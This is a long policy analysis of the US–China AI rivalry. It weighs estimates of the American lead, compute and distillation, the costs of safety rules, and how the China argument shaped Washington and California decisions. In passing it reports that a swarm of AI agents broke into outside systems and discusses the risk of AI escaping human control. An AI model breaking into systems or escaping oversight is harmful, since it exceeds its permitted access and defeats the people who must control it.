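Some evidence suggests that the race framing does harm, though it is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures, Transformer reports. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a peer-reviewed article, finds anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in the "arms race" language. That rhetoric could hurt American companies, since many of their best researchers studied in China.

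However, rhetoric is unlikely to be the main cause of the rivalry. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American chip controls have affected Chinese companies more than any speech, and China would still want its own chips if American officials stopped talking about a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy".

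The talk could also become dangerous if Beijing believed it. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. He also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. The accusation is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

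### A ban that does not wait for China

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the most drastic American restraint on AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, announced their bill on 3 September 2026, and they unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

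Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Arguably, the best models already on sale do that, so the ban might cover much more than the name suggests. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

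Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence in the United States whether or not China consented. It would also have the government seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders's comparison with the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan was "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, the senator asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information, agree on red lines for dangerous behaviour and make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

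Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it leaves open what would happen if China carried on. The sponsors' better answer is that an uncontrollable machine would be just as dangerous to Americans if an American company built it.

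Reagan's example also helps opponents of Sanders and Casar. Reagan negotiated after a military build-up, when he had missiles to trade away, while Sanders and Casar would stop American AI development first. America would still have its existing models, chips and data centres to bargain with, but they would lose value the longer the pause lasted.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". In April, when Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol, Responsible Statecraft called him the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation on the danger. By September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's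 China committee, was also calling for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

### The competition without the metaphor

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered Sanders's April event by saying that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

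The best argument for letting the race guide domestic policy does not assume that the race has an end. Congress can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic because they are in America. If the best models came from Hangzhou and Beijing, American safety law would cover the second-best ones, and American businesses that wanted the best would have to accept whatever precautions Chinese developers had taken. American negotiators would also have less to offer in return for inspections. A government that ignored the competition could therefore lose the power to make the rules that critics of the race want.

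Many critics accept much of the case for competing with China on AI. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having and would pursue it through chips, electricity and a reputation for safe, reliable models. Khawam says "the competition itself is real", and Bauschard thinks America has to keep up with China. Chan doubts that China is running the race American policymakers imagine, but still told Congress that the United States must keep its best models ahead.

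The reply is strong against an open-ended pause, which could last long enough for the most advanced AI development to move abroad. It is much weaker against audits or incident reports, unless those would erase much of America's lead. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, agrees that it matters a lot who builds the most powerful AI first, but thinks safety rules affect the outcome so little that "even the sign is uncertain".

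## How large the American lead is and what domestic rules would cost it

Whether the United States can adopt a given rule without losing its lead in AI depends on how far ahead its companies are and how long the rule would delay them. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from two to nine months, though people in Washington tend to quote a single number. The estimates are based on different models and tests, and on different definitions of being behind.

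### The lead in months

In April 2026 Mahmood told the House's China committee that Chinese AI was "generally considered to be about seven months behind America's". He took the number from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch calculated how long ago the best American model had last scored no higher than the best Chinese model to date, counting scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

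Seven months was therefore an average over three years, and Epoch's data ended in December 2025. By then, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months by the same method. Mahmood said the pattern had continued into April 2026. Moriarty reported that Sacks gave a range of six to nine months in June, which fits these numbers well.

CAISI evaluated a DeepSeek model in May, and an online discussion of the results was titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter thought DeepSeek had tuned the model well for public benchmarks, but that it was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on held-out tasks, which developers cannot practise on. Held-out tests are harder to game, but outsiders cannot check them. The commenter also noted a less charitable reading, that an American agency had found American models best on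 tests only it could run.

The newest estimate of the American lead is much shorter, at about three months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with proprietary ones on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* had already put the lead at roughly two to three months.

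Raschka's figure also shows how quickly such numbers change. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's trained parameters on 4 November. It grew to 93 although neither model had changed, and it will grow by one day each day until a Chinese developer releases something better. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that scores rise in jumps as companies release models, and that two models rarely have the same score. A researcher can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it, but the measured gap will then be too short or too long. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results and measure the distance between them.

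Estimates of the American lead can nearly double depending on the method. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. That gap is a rough guide to China's lag, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But Epoch AI also estimated that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace, gaining eight points takes almost seven months. Both figures can be right if American models improved unusually fast in early 2026.

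All these methods rely on public releases, but Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company kept its strongest model private for three months, its real lead would be longer than public rankings show.

### Why a 3% gap can be a large one

Other trackers express the lead as a percentage of a test score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) gave Stanford's figure, 2.7%, alongside Mahmood's seven months. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with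 US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3%.

At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis made its main index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Kimi fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, or 28% lower. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, Kimi was only 8% behind.

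Easy questions make the percentage gap between two models look small. If both models answer the 90 easy questions on a 100-question test, and one solves nine of the hard questions while the other solves six, they score 99% and 96%. The gap is only three percentage points, but the first model solved 50% more of the hard questions. Those questions are the better guide for national security, because an ability to break into well-defended computers would show up there. A company choosing a model to answer customers' emails can reasonably go by the overall scores.

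Qi suspects that American models have pulled ahead since the summer because AI now helps build them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, pointed instead to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If Qi is right, the lead could grow without help from Washington, but delays to American companies would also do more harm. Most of the evidence is consistent with a lead of three to nine months, and the upper half of that range seems more likely for difficult work.

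### Compute, cost and adoption

America's lead in compute is far larger than its lead in models. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027 (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He also cited an IFP estimate that the computing capacity America produces in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's would equal between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much.

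Chinese developers have access to more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they can also use older American chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, around a third of all the compute in China. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

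*美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) ("American AI experts visit Chinese laboratories"), Huxiu's Chinese version of a report by Azhar and Petrovic, describes a week of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. Azhar and Petrovic estimated that China has an eighth of America's usable compute and is two to three years behind in compute, but that its models are only six to eight months behind. They calculated that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the usual trends predict.

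Some of those savings come from the attention mechanism, which a model uses to relate each piece of text to all the others. It requires much more computation as texts get longer. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese laboratories found ways to cut the complexity of these calculations by a factor of ten (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

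Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, denies that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones and blames most such claims on bad accounting of chips. He has a point about the accounting, because if nobody knows within a factor of five how many chips smugglers brought in, uncounted chips may explain some of the apparent efficiency. But DeepSeek and others have published methods that do save compute, and Azhar and Petrovic found that many Chinese laboratories had adopted one of DeepSeek's within a year.

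A country also needs only a small part of its chips to train one good model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* therefore argues that export controls harm a whole industry more than a single training run. A shortage leaves companies fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers. Azhar and Petrovic report that more than half of China's AI compute already goes to running models for users. America could in principle run many more copies of its models at once than China could. Test scores do not measure this advantage, which matters more as AI takes over research.

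Chinese companies lead on cost. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models kept their advantage on the most complex work.

Chinese companies may lead on adoption too, though this is harder to measure. The Asia Society noted that four of the six most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in April were Chinese. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese services were processing 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February, more than twice as many as the main Western suppliers. Alexander thinks Beijing has accepted that Chinese models will be a year or two behind for the next decade while it concentrates on adoption.

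### How much China copies

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, could explain why models trained on so little compute stay so close to the leading ones. It takes far fewer expensive experiments than discovering how to produce good answers in the first place.

Distillation has grown quickly. According to Mahmood, DeepSeek's researchers probably needed only a few accounts and a few thousand examples in their first attempts. By February 2026, Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. OpenAI reported that distillers also used its models to filter training data and to grade other models' answers in place of people.

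In their September advisory on the six Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies said the distillation campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their developers, according to the Associated Press (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

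Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Both explanations can be partly true, since a company can design an attention mechanism that needs less computation and also train its model on Claude's answers. An essay in Just Security concluded that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which is a more modest claim than the agencies' and easier to defend.

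Mahmood's strongest argument is that independent inventors would be very unlikely to stay a few months behind year after year, whereas copiers naturally would. But the gap Epoch found was not very steady, varying between four and 14 months. Competitors can also follow a leader without copying its answers, as they did after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Mahmood admits it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

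White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting and stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, some of the apparent strength of Chinese models comes from American models. The Chinese models' poor results on Artificial Analysis's harder tests are consistent with this, but a shortage of compute could also explain them.

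### What a delay would cost

Supporters of pacing argue that slowing American companies also slows the Chinese developers who copy them. The following formula is only an illustration, but it shows how much this could matter:

**remaining lead = L − d(1 − s)**

L is the lead in months before the delay, d is how long the delay lasts, and s is the share of the delay that passes on to Chinese developers. s ranges from 0, if they copy nothing and keep their full pace, to 1, if they depend entirely on American models and stop when the Americans stop.

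A three-month delay would cut a seven-month American lead to four months if none of the delay passed on to China (s = 0), or to five and a half months if half of it did (s = 0.5). The table shows how a three-month delay would change other leads, and the longest delay America could accept.

| Lead at the start | Left after 3 months' delay, s = 0 | Left after 3 months' delay, s = 0.5 | Delay that uses up the whole lead, s = 0.5 |
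|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 18 months |

A three-month halt that did not affect China would wipe out the American lead if Raschka's figure is right, but would leave at least half of it if Sacks's is.

People who favour pacing need to know *s*, and so far they are guessing. *America First* suggests measuring what share of each new foreign model comes from the public abilities of American ones, but calls its own argument speculation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) proposes estimating the gap during an American slowdown instead of using today's gap. It separates the Chinese capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that come from America. The American sources include smuggled chips,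 distillation, training environments that Chinese companies buy, espionage, and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work.

A slowdown would cut off only some of that American help. Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy, but their smuggled chips would keep running. So s is probably smaller than America's total contribution to Chinese AI. s would also fall the longer the slowdown lasted. A successful crackdown on distillation would slow China from the start, but Chinese developers who could no longer copy American models would also have less reason to slow down when American companies did.

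### Late releases and lost development time

The formula assumes that American companies stop improving their models during the delay. A rule that only postpones release reduces the lead much less, because a company can train its next model and use the finished one in its own research while officials test it. The review in Trump's June order, for example, lasts up to 30 days. With a delay of that length, the tenth model would reach the public a month late, just like the first, so the public lead would shrink by only one month in total.

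Chinese developers would also have to wait a month longer to distil each model. That might slow their progress but not the American company's, so the American lead in unreleased models could grow even as its lead in released models shrank. *America First* similarly argues that coordination among American companies might slow progress in publicly available capabilities while preserving their lead.

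Delaying a release still harms the company. It earns nothing from the model while it waits, some customers may switch to a Chinese model, and its staff learn less about how people use and misuse the product. A rich company can withstand this for a month, but a startup that needs the income from one model to fund the next may have to stop development as well as delay the release.

Repeated interruptions to development add up. Suppose a rule takes away one month of American companies' development time on each of three models a year. If nothing else changed, a seven-month lead would disappear in two years and four months if s were 0, or in four years and eight months if it were 0.5. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would interrupt development in this way, because it would keep a company from using its new model to build the next. If AI is already speeding up its own development, each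 lost month would set companies back more than the one before, and the formula would underestimate the damage.

### One or two per cent

Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules like California's SB 53, starting with testing models for catastrophic abilities. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at roughly $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that cost.

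People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He guessed that audits and chip checks would add another 1%. With both added, a company that could afford to train a model ten times as large as China's best could still afford one about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, rules that raise costs by 2%, as he estimates, would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if they raised costs by 20%, ten times his estimate, they would shorten it by only one to two months.

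Alexander's argument is persuasive about the rules he had in mind in late 2025, but money is a poor measure of a rule that makes companies wait. OpenAI could easily pay for a hundred more testers, but it could not recover three months lost because a regulator refused to let it proceed. His estimate of 1% or 2% therefore can't be assumed to apply to the stricter rules that Amodei has proposed since.

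Alexander acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out businesses that use AI. Colorado's 2024 law would have made schools, hospitals and employers assess their AI systems for discrimination every year and notify everyone affected by a decision. Such costs fall on thousands of small organisations and slow the adoption of AI. America's lead in adoption is doubtful, and more compute would not help much there. The competition argument is therefore stronger against laws like Colorado's than against SB 53.

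Developers' own records under SB 53 would be better evidence than Alexander's guesses. The most useful figure would be the number of days by which a release or training run slipped, followed by staff hours and the compute used for required tests. The EU's AI Act needs a separate calculation because it also puts duties on organisations that use AI. Both calculations should use what the companies would have done anyway as the baseline, since Anthropic and OpenAI already tested their models before any law required it.

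Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and if a company improves its security as a result, its models become harder for Chinese spies to steal. The theft of one model could shorten the lead more than years of paperwork would. Location checks on chips would also help officials catch smugglers.

Decisions about chip sales could matter far more than any of these rules. Alexander cites IFP's projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Large legal exports of advanced Nvidia chips could cut that to about twice as much. A fall from ten times to twice would shorten the American lead by eight to 17 months, using the same conversion that gives three to six days for the safety rules.

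## Whether citing China has changed decisions in Washington

American politicians cite China for and against all kinds of policies, and it is often hard to tell whether the argument persuaded anyone or only justified a decision the speaker had already made. Few of them estimate how many months a policy would take off the American lead over China. If they judged policies that way, they would worry far more about chip sales to China than about incident reports.

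The best evidence would be a case in which an official was about to do one thing, heard the argument about competition with China, and did something else without another good reason to change course. No recent decision fully fits that description, though one of Trump's comes close.

### One phrase for many bills

Members of Congress connect the race with China to almost anything that involves electricity, chips or construction. Roll Call collected examples from both parties, most of them from January 2026.

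| Member | Party | Policy the member tied to the race |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie, Kentucky | Republican | Letting the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries of critical minerals |
| Andy Barr, Kentucky | Republican | More coal production, to power data centres |
| Jake Ellzey, Texas | Republican | Investment in "advanced energy solutions" for data centres |
| Brian Mast, Florida | Republican | Security mechanisms that show where exported chips have gone |
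| Gregory Meeks, New York | Democrat | Limits on selling the most advanced chips to China |

Guthrie had also brought up China at a hearing on broadband permits the previous September, comparing how fast the two countries build high-speed railways. Barr said that China's new coal-fired power stations had put America "on the precipice of losing the AI race". Both men represent Kentucky, a coal-mining state, and would probably want more coal and faster permits even if China had no AI companies.

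The chip bills are different, because nobody would limit sales to China if there were no Chinese rival. But the rivalry alone does not determine whether officials allow a sale. Stephan Lang, the former ambassador, told Roll Call that some people want to prevent China from developing the technology, while others want China to depend on American products. An official in the first group would block a chip sale that one in the second would approve, and both could say they were trying to win the race.

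Members of the House's China committee cited China in most of these ways at a single hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", on the morning of 25 June 2025. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, asked about chip smuggling. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, said that America could not deport the researchers it depended on to build AI, and announced a bill that would require advanced AI to be safe. Seth Moulton, another Democrat, suggested an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Darin LaHood, a Republican, worried about a patchwork of state laws.

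The witnesses were also divided. When a member asked the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken what mistakes Congress might make, he named both weak export controls and overregulation. Jack Clark of Anthropic saw little conflict between safety and speed, arguing that people buy more cars when cars have seat belts and airbags. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguished an ordinary contest for wealth and military power from a race to superintelligence that both countries could lose.

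In April 2026, Mahmood used the rivalry to argue before the same committee for compulsory security standards at American AI companies, which would be a restraint on them.

Nobody seems to have counted how often members of Congress cite competition with China, or compared those statements with their votes. But if the AI race can be used to argue for coal, chip bans, immigration and a treaty, citing it doesn't help an undecided member choose among them. It probably does more to get a bill a hearing than to win votes. A committee chairman with a minerals bill, for example, is more likely to get attention for it if he can call it an AI bill.

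The argument has limited appeal to voters too. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37% of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that the race might make data centres "more palatable" to Republicans. But he said politicians had asked voters to accept higher energy prices for the sake of national security during the war in Iran, and that voters "by and large aren't buying that".

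### The order Trump would not sign

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Administration officials drafted an order that would let the government examine such models before their release, and technology executives planned to watch Trump sign it at the White House on 21 May.

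Trump called off the signing of the executive order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

Press accounts of the May draft don't fully agree. *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the draft would have asked companies for up to 90 days of government review and already contained the cybersecurity measures. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) called the draft "broader" but did not describe what Trump had removed. O'Brien wrote on the day of the signing that it was unclear how much the versions differed.

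| Subject | May draft, as reported | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Participation | Voluntary, according to O'Brien | Voluntary |
| Clause ruling out compulsory licences | Unclear | Yes |
| Measures to strengthen cyber defences | Yes | Yes |

If the Washington Examiner was right about the 90 days, Trump's objection cut the review by up to two months. The shorter review would do little for the American lead, because a review before release does not interrupt development. The review was also voluntary in both versions, so a company that thought 90 days would help China could have refused it.

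People around Trump had other reasons to want a change. AI companies earn money sooner when reviews are short, whatever Chinese companies are doing. According to Mitchell, the postponement reportedly followed calls to the president from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The Washington Examiner named Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, as reported influences on the final order, which includes a clause against compulsory licences. Trump also gave a vaguer reason in May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft.

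By June, the official explanation had changed. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models because such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", a sentence that did not mention China. The change suggests that Trump's staff had several objections to government review and chose among them, though it does not prove that he was insincere in May.

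The competition argument probably affected this decision. Trump gave it as his reason on the day, before anyone had drafted a statement for him, and Sacks has made the same argument in public many times. Most likely, Sacks and the executives disliked the draft for several reasons, and competition with China was the one that persuaded Trump.

Yet the argument did not stop the order. Trump had revoked Biden's testing rules on his first day back in office, but 16 months later he set up his own testing programme. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Fear of cyberattacks led a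 reluctant president to accept testing, while rivalry with China affected how long the tests could take.

### The Senate vote on state laws

A year earlier, the competition argument had failed badly in the Senate. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that American companies could not beat China while obeying fifty sets of rules. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, but that vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because hardly any members based their vote on the AI provision. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

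In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money so it could stay in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the House version, and seventeen Republican governors then asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz under which the moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which matter to Nashville's musicians. She then decided that the exemptions were too weak and proposed removing the moratorium. In the early hours of 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

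The vote margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had no reason to cast a losing vote for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. He blamed the defeat on several opponents, including China, Gavin Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union, but did not mention the Republican governors who also opposed it.

Senators could vote this way without rejecting the competition argument. Blackburn, a harsh critic of the Chinese government, could believe that state laws gave China some advantage and still think that protecting children and musicians mattered more. The July 2025 vote therefore shows that the competition argument did not outweigh senators' other concerns.

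### The price of preemption

The White House kept trying to limit state AI rules. The AI Action Plan proposed steering federal money away from states whose rules it considered burdensome, and in November 2025 Trump asked Congress for a single federal standard, warning that China would otherwise catch up easily. He suggested attaching the standard to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republican leaders left it out in December because too many members of both parties objected.

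Trump then acted alone, signing an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws and withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them.

The order emphasizes the race with foreign adversaries, but Trump had other complaints about state laws. He objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers, which is an argument about political bias. Technology investors had also lobbied against state rules for years. Competition with China may have made Trump more determined to act, but he had enough other reasons to do so.

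The order also changed less than its supporters wanted. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the laws would stay in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. About a week later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national AI standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft bill that offered companies less than the 2025 moratorium had. The bill would override state laws on AI development for three years and require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the bill would also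 extend, through fiscal 2035, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

Supporters of preempting state AI laws had first sought ten years of preemption with no federal safety rules in return, then five years with exemptions, then three years with federal duties attached. They needed Democratic votes to pass an ordinary bill in the Senate, and warnings about China had not won those votes. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Supporters who want preemption for competitive reasons therefore have to accept some restraint to get it.

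### Newsom's two decisions

California allows a closer comparison, because the same governor heard the competition argument about two AI safety bills a year apart.

The first bill, SB 1047, reached Gavin Newsom in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and maintain the ability to shut their models down. The state could have sued those that failed to comply. Opponents warned that the bill would help China. OpenAI argued in a letter that AI should be regulated by federal rather than state rules because of its importance to national security and American competitiveness.

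Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention China. The message is consistent with worry about California's own industry, which could lose companies to Texas as easily as to China.

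Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the meantime, DeepSeek had released R1, OpenAI had told the White House that the American lead was narrowing, and Trump had made AI dominance national policy. If fear of China had caused the veto, it should have been a stronger reason to veto SB 53.

The bills were very different, however. SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and it capped fines at $1 million per violation. It drew on a report by an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. By then Newsom was also one of Trump's main opponents and could present California as doing what Washington would not.

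These two decisions suggest that the burden a bill places on companies matters more than the state of competition with China. The competition argument may still have had an indirect effect, since the people who drafted SB 53 knew why SB 1047 had failed and wrote a bill the industry could accept. But they would have had to do the same for any well-organised industry, even one without foreign competitors.

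### Autumn 2026

In September 2026, Congress was under more pressure to restrain the AI industry than ever before. That month, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned about the dangers of their companies' products, and the heads of the main American AI companies called for a slowdown. A swarm of AI agents had also recently broken into outside systems.

Trump responded to the warnings on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland. He blamed "a lot of negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, and added his line about whoever wins AI (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). The next day he wrote in a post that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI" (linked in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

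That is a poor description of Chinese policy, since Xi has called for human control of AI. Trump also made arguments in the post that had nothing to do with China. He wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, and complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get.

Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that there could be no moratorium on developing AI, because "then we will lose our edge to China", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. But only one of the main proposals before Congress, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would have stopped development. The others would have required tests, reports or an emergency switch.

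Johnson had other reasons for not bringing those to a vote. He thought the companies could regulate themselves, and he said on television that Congress should not rush into rules it did not yet understand. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". Members could have accepted everything he said about China and still voted for incident reports.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position in September 2026 |
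|---|---|---|
| Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control | The sponsors were asking congressional leaders for a vote |
| Senators John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them | Negotiators had not released a text, and their talks had stalled |
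| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require public safety frameworks and override state laws on AI development for three years | The sponsors had introduced the bill but lacked enough support |
| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Lieu was urging colleagues to support it |

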